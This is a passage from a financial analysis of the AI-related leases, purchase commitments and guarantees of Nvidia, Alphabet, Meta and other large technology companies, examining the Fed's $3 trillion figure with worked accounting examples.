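Boardroom Alpha puts Nvidia's supply-related commitments at $50.3 billion in October 2025. Nvidia reported $119 billion by April 2026 and $279 billion by July. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a figure of $390 billion after the company's third-quarter results in November. The Fed's chart ends in June, so it excludes the last increase of $111 billion.

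The table compares these commitments with Nvidia's sales. The last column shows the commitments divided by Nvidia's cost of producing the goods it sold that quarter.

| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Revenue in the quarter | Commitments in quarters of production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 5.8 |
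| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 13.4 |

In a year, Nvidia's supplies on order grew from less than a year's worth to more than three years' worth at its current rate of production. Nvidia would use them up sooner if sales kept growing as they have, but if sales levelled off, it would already have ordered most of what it needed until early 2030.

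Ordering so far ahead also keeps supplies away from competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* (2026) argues that Nvidia's purchasing leaves them without enough capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and at other contractors. It also says that before Jensen Huang resigned, he had reportedly begun to doubt that the strategy could last. The article says supply commitments grew by almost $250 billion in a single quarter, but the figures in Nvidia's filing show an increase of $160 billion.

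Nvidia warns in the same filing that its estimates of demand can be wrong. Customers may delay purchases because they lack money or a finished data center to put the chips in. Construction delays are therefore a risk for Nvidia as well as for developers, because Nvidia may still have to pay for the memory on schedule.

Nvidia has also committed to rent computing power from AI cloud companies that buy its equipment, typically for six years, under agreements it introduced in mid-2026. The cloud company can withdraw the capacity and sell it to someone else at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. These commitments came to $36 billion in July, separate from the $279 billion for supplies. Nvidia will pay most of this money only if other customers don't want the capacity, which makes the agreements similar to guarantees. Peddie also reports $29 billion of cloud agreements, which are probably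 separate from the $36 billion because Kress described them as supporting Nvidia's own research.

### The other five companies and the question of what is AI

Alphabet and Nvidia account for just over half of the $1.93 trillion. Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle account for the remaining $944 billion or so, an average of about $190 billion each. Cape Fear Advisors names Alphabet's and Nvidia's contracts as the leading ones, so probably none of the other five companies has more than Nvidia's $279 billion. The four hyperscalers among the five need servers, networking equipment and power, while Broadcom, like Nvidia, needs manufacturing capacity for the chips it designs.

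Not all of these commitments are for AI. Alphabet's content licenses are not, though they must be a small part of its $707.0 billion if supply agreements are the significant majority. Electricity and servers are harder to classify, because the same data centers also run Google Search, YouTube and email. Alphabet's supply agreements also cover components for inventory, meaning goods it intends to sell. The components could be for phones as well as AI equipment it sells to other companies.

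Nvidia's Edge Computing business, which sells products for PCs and workstations among other things, brought in about 7% of the company's revenue in the quarter to July. If it accounts for a similar share of Nvidia's $279 billion in supply commitments, roughly $20 billion is for products that do not go into data centers. The amount is probably smaller, because data center sales are growing much faster and most of the recent increase in commitments was for memory.

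The Fed does not say how it decided what to count in this category, as Cape Fear Advisors points out. The size of its figure suggests that the staff added up the companies' totals without separating out AI. Cape Fear's reconstruction of the figure, which includes Alphabet's content licenses, gives $2.04 trillion for contracts and guarantees together, slightly less than the $2.07 trillion it measured on the Fed's chart. If the staff had removed everything unrelated to AI, the Fed's figure should have been lower than Cape Fear's. The staff was probably right not to try, because the filings don't give enough detail to do it well. But this part of the $3 trillion is better described as purchase commitments by AI companies than as commitments to spend on AI.

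### A take-or-pay contract when demand halves

Suppose a company that builds AI servers has agreed to buy a million memory modules a year at $1,000 each, with three years left on the contract. It must pay $1 billion a year, or $3 billion in all, whether or not it takes the modules. Each module goes into a product that sells for $1,500 and costs another $300 to make. In a normal year, the company takes in $1.5 billion, pays $1 billion for modules and $300 million for everything else, and earns $200 million.

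Then demand for its products halves. The company still owes $1 billion a year but can use only 500,000 modules. It tries to resell the other 500,000, but other buyers have cut back too, and the market price has fallen to $600. The surplus cost $500 million and sells for $300 million, so the company loses $200 million a year on it. Its result for the year is:

$750 million from products + $300 million from resale − $1,000 million for modules − $150 million of other costs = −$100 million

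Without the minimum, it could have halved its order and earned $100 million.

The loss appears in the accounts before the company has paid most of the money. Because the modules are inventory, the company records the $600 million loss on all three years of surplus as soon as the fall in demand is clear. It records no loss on the modules it can still use, even though it pays $400 more than the market price for each, because its products still sell for more than they cost to make. After the initial charge, the company reports a profit of $100 million a year, even though it pays out $100 million a year more than it takes in.

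The loss would be much larger if the surplus had no resale value. This could happen if the contract forbade resale, if the modules fitted only one company's products, or if the contract was for computing time that nobody else wanted. The company would then lose $500 million a year, or $1.5 billion over three years. A cloud company that had ordered the modules for its own servers would lose the same amount but report it later, as it resold modules or wrote down idle equipment.

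A company with spare memory could probably sell it easily now. The trade site CIO Dive reported that Nvidia expects the memory shortage to last through January 2028, the end of its 2028 fiscal year. But AI demand caused much of the shortage. A fall in demand large enough to leave Nvidia with a lot of surplus memory would probably also end the shortage, so Nvidia would be selling when prices were low. Some of the memory in AI chips is also a kind that ordinary phones and PCs don't use.

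### Ordinary costs or something like debt

One view is that these contracts are normal, though very large, business costs. Any growing manufacturer orders parts before it sells the finished products, and nobody counts a supermarket's next milk delivery as debt. The companies will receive chips and electricity for their money, and they expect to earn revenue from them. On its August earnings call, Nvidia (2026) said that the cloud industry's backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted for but the companies have not yet earned, had passed $2 trillion. That is slightly more than the total of all seven companies' purchase contracts. Nvidia also said that capital expenditure at the five largest hyperscalers would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, and much of that would be spent on chips.

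The comparison with the backlog is weaker than it looks, because backlog is revenue that has to cover rent, staff and other costs as well as equipment, and because it depends on whether the customers can pay. Nvidia says in its filing that AI model makers and AI clouds cannot yet get enough investment-grade financing for the infrastructure they need. These are the customers most likely to break their contracts in a downturn. On its July earnings call, Alphabet (2026) reported a cloud backlog of $514 billion, or about 73 cents for each dollar of its purchase commitments. But Alphabet can also rely on advertising, and its total revenue is close to $480 billion a year at the latest quarter's rate.

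The main argument for treating the contracts like debt is that the payments are fixed while the revenue is not. In the example above, the take-or-pay contract turned a profit of $100 million into a loss of $100 million, just as a loan with payments of $200 million a year would have. A company that can't meet its minimum payments out of revenue has to use its savings or borrow, and if it borrows, the commitment becomes debt.

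Alphabet already depends on outside money while demand is strong. Heavy spending on AI pushed its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, below zero in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026). In the first half of the year, Alphabet issued about $52 billion of bonds and raised $49.5 billion by selling common and preferred stock. It could probably raise more in a mild downturn, but in a severe one investors would want better terms just as the payments to suppliers fell due.

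A purchase contract still differs from a loan. The buyer gets goods that are usually worth something, and the supplier may agree to a delay or a smaller order to keep an important customer. American gas pipeline companies signed take-or-pay contracts during the shortages of the 1970s. When demand and prices fell in the 1980s, they owed billions of dollars for gas they could not sell. Most gas producers settled for a fraction of the amount due, though one large pipeline group, Columbia Gas, went bankrupt in 1991 over contracts it could not afford. Such settlements move part of the buyer's loss to the supplier, and a supplier that has borrowed to build a factory may be unable to afford that loss.

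Nvidia could probably absorb a large loss on its orders. If half of its $390 billion of supply commitments turned out to be surplus and sold for 60 cents on the dollar, it would lose about $78 billion, roughly equal to the $77.5 billion of operating income it reported for the three months to October. Its income would also be falling at the time, so the loss might take a year or more of reduced profits to cover. Because goods can be used or resold, the nominal value of the seven companies' purchase contracts is much larger than what they would lose if demand for AI fell, except on contracts for things that they could neither use nor resell.

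## Guarantees given for other companies' debts and buildings

The seven companies have also promised to pay if certain other companies default or certain buildings and chips lose value. Cape Fear Advisors found $115 billion of these guarantees in company filings from around mid-2026, about 4% of its rebuilt total. A guarantor usually gets something in return, such as a data center to rent or a customer for its chips.

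### Two kinds of promise

The baker who promised to pay off her courier's van loan gave a credit backstop, because she pays if he doesn't. Suppose instead that a leasing company owns the van, and she promises the company that the van will be worth at least $6,000 when the lease ends. This is a residual value guarantee. She may have to pay if the van is worth less than that, even if the courier never misses a payment.

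| | Residual value guarantee | Credit backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The asset is worth less than the agreed sum at a set date or when a lease ends | A tenant or borrower fails to pay |
| Size of payment | The shortfall in value, up to a cap | The unpaid rent or debt, up to a cap |
| Timing | Usually one payment, after a sale or valuation | Payments can start soon after the default and last for years |

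For a residual value guarantee, the formula is:

payment = the smaller of C and (G − V), but never less than zero

Here G is the guaranteed value, V is the actual value and C is the cap on the payment. Suppose a company guarantees that a data center will be worth $10 billion when the lease ends and caps its payment at $4 billion. If the owner can sell the building for $7 billion, the guarantor pays the $3 billion difference. If it sells for $5 billion, the shortfall is $5 billion, so the guarantor pays $4 billion and the owner or its lenders lose the other $1 billion. If it sells for $11 billion, the guarantor pays nothing and gets no share of the gain.

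The cost of a credit backstop depends on how quickly the landlord finds a new tenant. Suppose a tenant owes $1 billion a year for 15 years and fails after five, which leaves $10 billion of rent unpaid. If a new tenant moves in at once for $700 million a year, the guarantor covers the remaining $300 million a year, or $3 billion in all. If the building stands empty for two years first, the guarantor pays $4.4 billion.

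### What the guarantor records

ASC 460, the American accounting rule on guarantees, generally requires a company to record a liability when it gives a guarantee, even if it does not expect to pay. The liability is the guarantee's fair value, roughly what an unrelated company would charge for the same promise. For a 5% chance of having to pay $3 billion, that would be around $150 million, before any discounting or extra charge for risk. The company must also disclose the most it might have to pay. Cape Fear Advisors added up these maximums to get its $115 billion.

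The company may also have to record a loss later. Under ASC 450, the rule on uncertain losses, it does so only when the loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. The rule does not define "probable" as a percentage, but accountants often take it to mean at least 70%. If the chance of paying the $3 billion rose from 5% to 60%, the company would still record no loss, although the expected cost would be $1.8 billion. At 80% it would record the full $3 billion. A guarantor can therefore report no loss while the risk grows, then report a large one in a single quarter.

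Many of the AI guarantees fall under other rules:

- Since 2020, large public companies have followed ASC 326 for most promises to pay someone else's debts. They record the expected loss from the start and do not wait for it to become probable.
- Some guarantees count as derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower defaults. Under ASC 815, the company estimates the fair value of a derivative again every quarter and normally reports the change in its profit.
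- A tenant that guarantees the value of the building it rents follows the lease rule, ASC 842. It adds to its lease liability only the amount it will probably owe on the guarantee.

### When a company must put the whole project on its balance sheet

The owners of a special purpose vehicle often invest so little of their own money that the vehicle could not borrow without support from someone else. Such a vehicle is usually a variable interest entity under ASC 810. A company must consolidate a variable interest entity, which means adding all of its assets and debts to the company's own, if both of these are true:

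- the company has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance
- the company must absorb losses, or can receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity

A company with a 20% stake may therefore have to consolidate an entity while the 80% owner does not. A large guarantee usually exposes the guarantor to significant losses, so most disputes are about who has power over the entity.

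### Meta's campus in Louisiana

Meta is building a data center campus called Hyperion in rural Louisiana. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture owned 20% by Meta and 80% by funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm. The buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $27 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025).

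Almost all of this money is borrowed. Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) reported that the bank Morgan Stanley had arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity for a special purpose vehicle. The equity is only about 8% of the total, so without other support the lenders could lose money if the campus's value fell by more than that. The lenders include PIMCO, a large bond investor, and the asset manager BlackRock, which bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025).

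Meta will rent the whole campus on renewable four-year operating leases. According to the blogger findvalue23 in *Study*, it also carries risks that a landlord normally bears. If construction runs late, Meta must still pay full rent and gets credits back gradually. It must also cover any costs above 105% of the budget, or about $28.4 billion on a $27 billion project.

The first term's $12.3 billion of rent would not repay the $27.3 billion of bonds, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or decides not to renew, and certain conditions hold, it must make a payment based on what the campus is worth at the time, capped at about $28 billion, slightly more than the bonds. Meta can owe both the rent and the guarantee payment on the same buildings, and Cape Fear Advisors notes that Meta adds the two, about $40 billion in total, when it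 states its maximum exposure.

The guarantee also gives Meta a reason to stay. If, for example, the guaranteed value is $25 billion when the first term ends in 2033 and the campus is worth only $15 billion, leaving would cost Meta $10 billion. Staying another four years at the same rent would cost $12.3 billion, but Meta would have the use of the campus. It might face the same choice again in 2037.

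Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers payment "not probable". As both tenant and guarantor, it appears to be following the lease rule, ASC 842. It also counts only four years of rent as a commitment, which implies that it is not reasonably certain to renew.

Both judgments can be right. If there is a 50% chance that Meta leaves in 2033, and a 60% chance that the campus would then be worth less than the guaranteed sum, the chance of a payment is only 30%. But a payment becomes more likely as Meta becomes less likely to stay, unless someone else wants the campus at a good price. If Meta left because demand for AI had slumped, other tenants would probably be hard to find.

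Meta does not consolidate the joint venture, so the venture's debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this treatment but named it as a critical audit matter, a label for judgments that an auditor found especially difficult. *Hyperion irony* (2026), a column in the finance magazine IFR, argues that the treatment fits poorly with the risk bond investors thought they were taking, presumably that of lending to Meta.

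The argument for consolidation is that Meta seems to have most of the practical control. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) points out that Meta knows how to run data centers, while Blue Owl is an investment company. Meta also manages the joint venture's construction and property. However, Blue Owl's funds own most of the venture, which would have to find another tenant or a buyer if Meta left. Deciding which to pursue would arguably affect the venture's value more than anything Meta does as manager. If Meta did have to consolidate the venture, about $27 billion of debt would appear on its balance sheet. The rent and the guarantee would drop out of its commitments, because Meta would owe them to an entity within its own accounts.

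Meta has since announced a second joint venture, with BlackRock, for a campus in El Paso, Texas, according to Verdict (2026). Augment's *Nvidia Guaranteed Up to $105B on OpenAI's Ohio Lease* mentions a residual value guarantee of about $13 billion in El Paso, presumably for the same campus. The news came in August, too late to be included in the mid-year total.

### Alphabet's backstops for data centers

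Alphabet has the largest total of guarantees in the mid-year count, at $51.4 billion. Of this, $43.8 billion backs other companies' payments on data centers, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025. In August 2025, for example, Google agreed to back $3.2 billion of the obligations of Fluidstack, a young cloud company, to the data center owner TeraWulf. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

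The backstops last up to 15 years, and the maximum Alphabet could owe falls as the other companies make their payments. If one of them defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease and use the space or sublet it. While computing power is scarce, the space could be worth almost as much as the rent. Under some conditions, or after a set period, Alphabet can pay a fee to end a backstop early, and it may recover part of the fee in cash or shares.

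Alphabet accounts for these backstops as credit derivatives under ASC 815. At the end of June it recorded a liability of $815 million, or about 1.9 cents per dollar of maximum exposure. Six months earlier it had recorded $69 million, or about 0.4 cents per dollar. The increase per dollar probably reflects riskier new backstops rather than greater worry about the older ones, because Alphabet reported a loss of only $77 million on all of these contracts in the first half of the year.

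The liability is an estimate, since nobody trades these contracts and Alphabet has to rely partly on its own assumptions about defaults. If a default cost Alphabet half of the amount it had guaranteed, a liability of 1.9 cents per dollar guaranteed would imply a chance of default of about 4% over the life of the contracts. That seems low for companies that needed a guarantee. Alphabet probably expects to recover most of its money by using or subletting the space, which would be harder in a slump.

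The other $7.6 billion helps energy companies order equipment with long delivery times for projects that will supply Alphabet with power. These are ordinary guarantees under ASC 460, and Alphabet considers their fair value immaterial. They were due to expire by September 2026. However, the accounting note *Commitments and Contingencies* lists $5.7 billion of similar guarantees at the end of 2025 that were due to expire by August, so Alphabet seems to replace them as they expire.

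Alphabet does not consolidate the vehicles it backs, saying that it does not direct the activities that most affect their performance. This is easier for Alphabet to argue than for Meta when Alphabet only backstops a site, because two other companies run and rent the building.

### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

The largest guarantee came after the period covered by the Fed's chart. On 17 August 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that it would provide credit guarantees for the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, and invest $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI will rent it on 20-year leases. The guarantees cover the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Nvidia can choose to support about 3.75 gigawatts more.

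Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reports that Nvidia had considered a guarantee of about $250 billion. It settled on a cap of $105 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, describes what would have to happen before Nvidia lost money:

1. OpenAI becomes insolvent, or misses a payment and does not make up for it in time.
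2. SB Energy tries to rent the site to someone else at the same price.
3. If it can't, it tries to sell the site.
4. Nvidia pays the remaining shortfall, up to the cap.
5. OpenAI has to repay Nvidia.

OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia would probably be worth little when Nvidia needed it, because OpenAI would have just defaulted. Nvidia would have to claim its money alongside OpenAI's other creditors.

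Press accounts disagree about what Nvidia has guaranteed. Dina writes that Nvidia is backing the buildings, not the rent, but State of AI titled its article *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes the guarantee as covering lease and power payments.

Nvidia's filings support parts of both descriptions. In the announcement it filed with the SEC on 17 August, Nvidia calls the contracts "residual value guaranties", according to Universal Asset Owners (2026). In its later quarterly report, it says the guarantees cover defined portions of the lease and power payments after certain tenant defaults. The guarantees therefore take effect after a default, as a credit backstop would, but Nvidia pays only what SB Energy cannot recover by renting or selling the site. If the campus lost half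 its value and OpenAI kept paying, Nvidia would owe nothing. Meta, by contrast, could owe money under its Louisiana guarantee even if no one had defaulted.

Nvidia's exposure will build up slowly. SB Energy plans to finish the campus in nine phases, the first in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease on that phase starts, and the amount falls over the following 20 years. Nvidia has not published the full schedule. As an illustration, if the nine guarantees were equal, started six months apart and declined evenly, the exposure would peak at about $95 billion four years after the first one started and fall to $63 billion by the ten-year mark. The guarantees also end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

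In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Washinmura's *OpenAI in Talks to Lease Giant Ohio Data Center* (2026) reports an early estimate of $500 billion or more for the full campus. The part Nvidia has guaranteed would account for a little over half of that. If computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of a campus's cost, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, Nvidia could expect well over $100 billion of sales, and more when OpenAI replaces the chips.

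Hong and others have asked whether such deals create artificial demand. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, denied that the Ohio deal was circular financing. Nvidia isn't giving OpenAI the money for the chips, which supports his view. But the guarantee makes it easier for an important customer to get the building where it will use them, so the deal at least closely resembles circular financing.

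Nvidia signed the guarantees three weeks after its quarter ended on 26 July, so it had nothing to record in that quarter's accounts. It could treat them as guarantees under ASC 460 or as derivatives under ASC 815, depending on the terms. Under either rule, the initial liability should be far less than $105 billion. Nvidia probably won't have to consolidate the campus, because SB Energy will build and operate it.

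Nvidia supports other data centers in smaller ways. In July it had $3.5 billion of backstops for AI cloud companies' rent, and it treats these backstops as derivatives. The cloud companies have put $712 million in escrow, enough to cover about a fifth of the maximum loss. Nvidia has also signed $20 billion of leases that it expects to hand over to other companies before or after the buildings open. If nobody takes over a lease, Nvidia owes the rent, so these contracts work much like backstops. They are counted as leases in the rebuilt total and are not included in the 4%.

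### Broadcom and the resale value of chips

Broadcom had $29 billion of guarantees at mid-year, about eight times as much as Nvidia. According to Washinmura, Reuters reported in June that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were financing a $35 billion expansion of computing capacity for the AI developer Anthropic, using Broadcom's chips. Some or all of Broadcom's guarantees may support this deal.

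Lenders that take chips as collateral have good reason to want a guarantee from the chipmaker, because chips become outdated much sooner than buildings and lenders have little experience of selling them in bulk. Suppose a special purpose vehicle buys $10 billion of chips with an $8 billion loan, repayable in equal parts over five years. The chipmaker guarantees that the chips will be worth at least the unpaid part of the loan, with its payment capped at $2 billion. After two years, the vehicle defaults and still owes $4.8 billion. If the lender sells the chips for $3 billion, the chipmaker pays the missing $1.8 billion. If they sell for $2.5 billion, the chipmaker pays $2 billion and the lender loses $300 million.

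A chipmaker can find buyers for used chips more easily than a bank can, but its new products help make the old ones obsolete. A glut of used chips would also reduce its sales of new ones, so the guarantee would cost it the most when its business was already doing badly.

If the chipmaker instead promises to buy the chips back at a fixed price, American revenue rules can require it to treat the original sale as a lease or a loan, which would delay the revenue. A promise to cover a lender's shortfall does not usually have this effect. It normally falls under ASC 460, the accounting standard for guarantees, unless its terms make it a derivative.

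### Why a small share can still matter

Meta's $28 billion and Oracle's $3.3 billion bring the mid-year total to $115 billion. Adding Nvidia's Ohio deal raises it to $220 billion, or about 7% of Cape Fear Advisors' rebuilt total. Alphabet's data center backstops arguably don't belong here, because Alphabet accounts for them as derivatives. Without them, the mid-year share would be about 2.3%. By any of these counts, the seven companies have promised far more for their own leases and orders than for other companies' obligations.

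A company usually gets less for money it pays on a guarantee than for money it pays on a lease or an order. Microsoft gets the use of a building for its rent, and Alphabet gets servers for its purchase payments. When Meta or Nvidia pays on a guarantee, most of the money covers a loss that someone else would have suffered. Alphabet's right to take over a lease is a partial exception.

Guarantees also affect how much other companies can borrow, as Meta's did in Louisiana. The Fed is concerned about such connections, through which the largest technology companies "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn." Most of the guarantees cost nothing unless another company fails, so the maximum is a poor guide to the likely loss, but it shows roughly how much of other companies' losses the guarantors could have to cover.

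The payments would probably come in clusters. A guarantor that backed many unrelated businesses could expect a few to fail each year, but nearly all the AI guarantees depend on demand for computing power, so many could fall due in the same slump. If OpenAI defaulted in Ohio, for example, Nvidia might have to pay SB Energy while losing a major customer.

The amounts are also growing quickly. Alphabet's data center backstops more than doubled in six months. Nvidia's guarantees rose from $3.5 billion in July to $108.5 billion with the Ohio deal and reached $118 billion by November, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). That was slightly more than all seven companies combined had guaranteed at mid-year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would remain selective about such deals.

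## What the $3 trillion total measures

The Fed added leases, purchase contracts and guarantees together at their full value. Barr described the result as the "potential maximum nominal value" of the companies' obligations, meaning that it is not adjusted for how likely each payment is ("maximum") or when it is due ("nominal"). Both choices make the total larger than the companies should expect the obligations to cost, but by very different amounts for each type.

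### The most a company could pay and what it should expect to pay

An expected cost is the average of the possible costs, weighted by how likely each one is. For a guarantee, the formula is:

expected cost = amount guaranteed × chance of having to pay × share the guarantor does not recover

Suppose a company guarantees $100 billion of another company's rent. It has a 5% chance of having to pay, and if it pays, it will recover 40% of the money by finding a new tenant. The expected cost is $100 billion × 0.05 × 0.60, or $3 billion, but a total of maximum possible payments would include the full $100 billion.

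At the same odds, the guarantees of up to $115 billion that Cape Fear Advisors found in the seven companies' filings would have an expected cost of about $3.5 billion. Nobody knows the real odds, but if the chance of payment were 20% and the guarantors recovered nothing, the expected cost would be $23 billion.

Expected costs can also mislead. The company in the example has an expected cost of $3 billion, but it will lose either nothing or $60 billion. If it instead gave ten guarantees of $10 billion each to unrelated businesses, with the same odds, the expected cost would still be $3 billion, but the chance of losing $18 billion or more would be only about 1%. If all ten businesses depended on demand for AI computing, they might fail together, and the chance of losing $60 billion could be close to 5%. The AI guarantees are more like this last case, so a regulator has good reason to look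 at the maximum loss as well as the average.

"Maximum" poorly describes the leases and purchase contracts. Cape Fear explains "potential maximum" as a ceiling that companies pay only if a specified event occurs, but that fits only the guarantees, which are about 4% of its rebuilt total. Microsoft will almost certainly pay most of its $329.1 billion of future rent as long as the landlords finish the buildings, so its expected payment is close to the maximum. Its expected loss is much smaller, because it loses money only on space that it can neither use profitably nor sublet for the full rent.

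The companies could end up paying more than the total. It leaves out rent for renewal periods, which at Meta's Louisiana campus could raise the bill from $12.3 billion to more than $60 billion over 20 years. Companies also sometimes pay more than their contracts require. In autumn 2007, Citigroup told investors that it had no contractual obligation to support investment vehicles it had set up. That December, it said it would move $49 billion of the vehicles' assets onto its own balance sheet to prevent ratings downgrades and forced sales (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

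### Payments due in different years

A nominal total counts a dollar of rent due in 2041 the same as a dollar due next year. Discounting the payments to present value would correct for this, but the companies do not publish full payment schedules, so any discounted total relies on assumptions. The table discounts Cape Fear's nominal figures at 5%, on the assumption that the leases run for 15 years from mid-2028 and that the companies pay for their purchases evenly until the end of 2030, roughly when Alphabet expects to complete most of its supply contracts.

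| Commitment | Nominal value | Present value in mid-2026 | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | $1.14 trillion | $0.72 trillion | 63 cents |
| Purchase contracts | $1.93 trillion | $1.73 trillion | 90 cents |
| Guarantees, left at their caps | $0.115 trillion | $0.115 trillion | 100 cents |
| Total | $3.18 trillion | $2.56 trillion | 81 cents |

Even at a rate of 7%, discounting would lower the $3 trillion total by only about a fifth, to a present value of about $2.4 trillion. The effect is large for the leases, whose rent is spread over decades, but most of the total is orders that fall due within a few years.

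### Why the same payments look smaller as debt

The Fed warns that its figures are "not directly comparable" with recorded debt, partly because the two treat interest differently. Suppose one company borrows $10.4 billion at 5% and repays it in 15 yearly installments of $1 billion. Its balance sheet initially shows a debt of $10.4 billion, because accountants leave out future interest. Another company signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year. It will pay the same amounts on the same dates, but the Fed's method counts $15 billion.

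The same adjustment would make the seven companies' recorded debt look larger. If they owed $800 billion in 5% bonds with an average of ten years left, they would pay $1.2 trillion including interest. The off-balance-sheet total would then be about two and a half times the debt, rather than almost four times.

Another difference between the two kinds of obligation is that bond investors have already handed over their money, while most of the landlords and suppliers have yet to deliver.

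### Rebuilding the total from the filings

The Fed did not break its total down by company. Cape Fear Advisors, a small advisory firm, tried to do so. For each company, it took the filing for the period that ended closest to 30 June 2026 and picked out the three kinds of commitment the Fed named. It counted guarantees at their caps and did not discount anything. The sum was $1.14 trillion + $1.93 trillion + $115 billion = $3.18 trillion.

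The firm says it has no direct position in the companies' securities. It also says it uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to prepare its work, and that several of the seven companies invest in Anthropic or supply it. Its figures are worth checking because of these ties, and because it is easy to make mistakes when reading footnotes from seven companies.

Company filings and the Reuters analysis of lease footnotes support most of the sum. The filings support about $1.37 trillion, made up of Microsoft's leases and the purchase contracts and guarantees of Alphabet and Nvidia. The Reuters analysis adds $761 billion in leases for Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet, which is consistent with Cape Fear's lease total. The remaining third, about $1.05 trillion, depends on Cape Fear's reading alone. Almost all of it is purchase contracts at the five companies other than Alphabet and Nvidia.

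Cape Fear's total is less than 4% above the $3.07 trillion it measured on the Fed's chart, but the parts match less well. The firm found about $140 billion more in leases than the chart shows and about $25 billion less in contracts and guarantees. The Fed may have left out Amazon's leases, which total $137.2 billion, or used a March figure for Meta, whose leases grew by $96 billion in the next three months. Either would explain most of the gap in leases, but measurements taken from a chart are too imprecise to show which explanation is right, if either is.

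The close match on contracts and guarantees could be partly coincidence. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in April and July rather than June, and Cape Fear used the July figure of $279 billion for Nvidia's supply commitments. If the Fed used the April figure of $119 billion, it must have counted roughly $185 billion of other commitments that Cape Fear left out. Alphabet's shorter-term orders, about $104 billion, could account for more than half of that.

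The Fed has not said which quarter it used for Nvidia, exactly which contracts it counted, or whether it included Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee in Ohio, which came seven weeks after the date on the chart. Barr's speech did not clarify these points. According to EconoTimes, his examples of the obligations were energy contracts, long-term data center leases and guarantees of resale values. That list leaves out orders for chips, memory and servers, which are probably the largest part of the total.

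### Promises that overlap

The rebuilt total includes Meta's Louisiana campus twice, once as rent and once as a guarantee. The rent and guarantee total about $40 billion, for a campus that will cost about $27 billion to build. Because Meta could owe both, a sum of maximum amounts should include both.

But Meta would pay the full $40 billion only if it left after four years and the campus was then worth almost nothing. If it stays, it pays more rent and owes nothing on the guarantee at that point. If there were a 30% chance that Meta would leave in 2033 and have to pay $10 billion on the guarantee, its expected bill up to that point would be $12.3 billion in rent plus $3 billion for the guarantee, or $15.3 billion, about 38% of the maximum.

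A larger overlap comes from the supply chain. Suppose a hyperscaler orders $100 billion of AI servers from a chip company, which then orders $30 billion of memory and manufacturing to make them. If the total includes both companies, it rises by $130 billion, even though the chip company will pay its suppliers with part of the hyperscaler's $100 billion.

Nvidia and Broadcom together probably had no more than about $560 billion of supply commitments, so this kind of double counting can account for at most 18% of the rebuilt total. The actual share should be considerably lower, because Nvidia also sells to governments, smaller cloud companies and other customers outside the seven.

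Whether to subtract the overlap depends on what the total is for:

- To measure how much AI equipment the companies will buy for use, an analyst should remove the chip company's $30 billion order.
- To measure what the seven owe to everyone else, the analyst should remove the $100 billion order, because that money stays within the group.
- To measure how much each company has promised, both orders belong in the total. If the hyperscaler fails to pay, the chip company still owes its suppliers $30 billion.

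The Fed is mostly interested in who could absorb losses, so it had a reasonable case for including both, but the total is a poor measure of the size of the AI buildout.

Adding the AI labs' contracts to the Fed's $3 trillion would count much of the same computing twice, because the hyperscalers have leased buildings and ordered equipment partly to serve these customers. *Fed governor flags $3.8 trillion in AI obligations while circular financing spreads* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 publicly disclosed AI financing deals. The deals involved $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and the companies that received the money committed to $1.4 trillion of future spending, largely on cloud services and chips.

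### What the count leaves out

The count covers only seven companies, and many of the firms that depend on them also have large obligations. Cape Fear lists six parties involved in the Ohio campus, including OpenAI as the tenant and SB Energy as the developer, but only Nvidia is one of the seven. The count excludes OpenAI's 20 years of rent, the developer's construction costs and the money for the power plants. It also excludes the debts of the special purpose vehicles that own leased data centers, although it includes the rent that should repay those debts.

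The $3 trillion also excludes leases that have already started, because those are on the balance sheet. The five hyperscalers had about $285 billion of these lease liabilities in mid-2026. Companies often report lease liabilities separately from bonds and loans, so a comparison of the $3 trillion with "debt" can easily leave them out of both figures.

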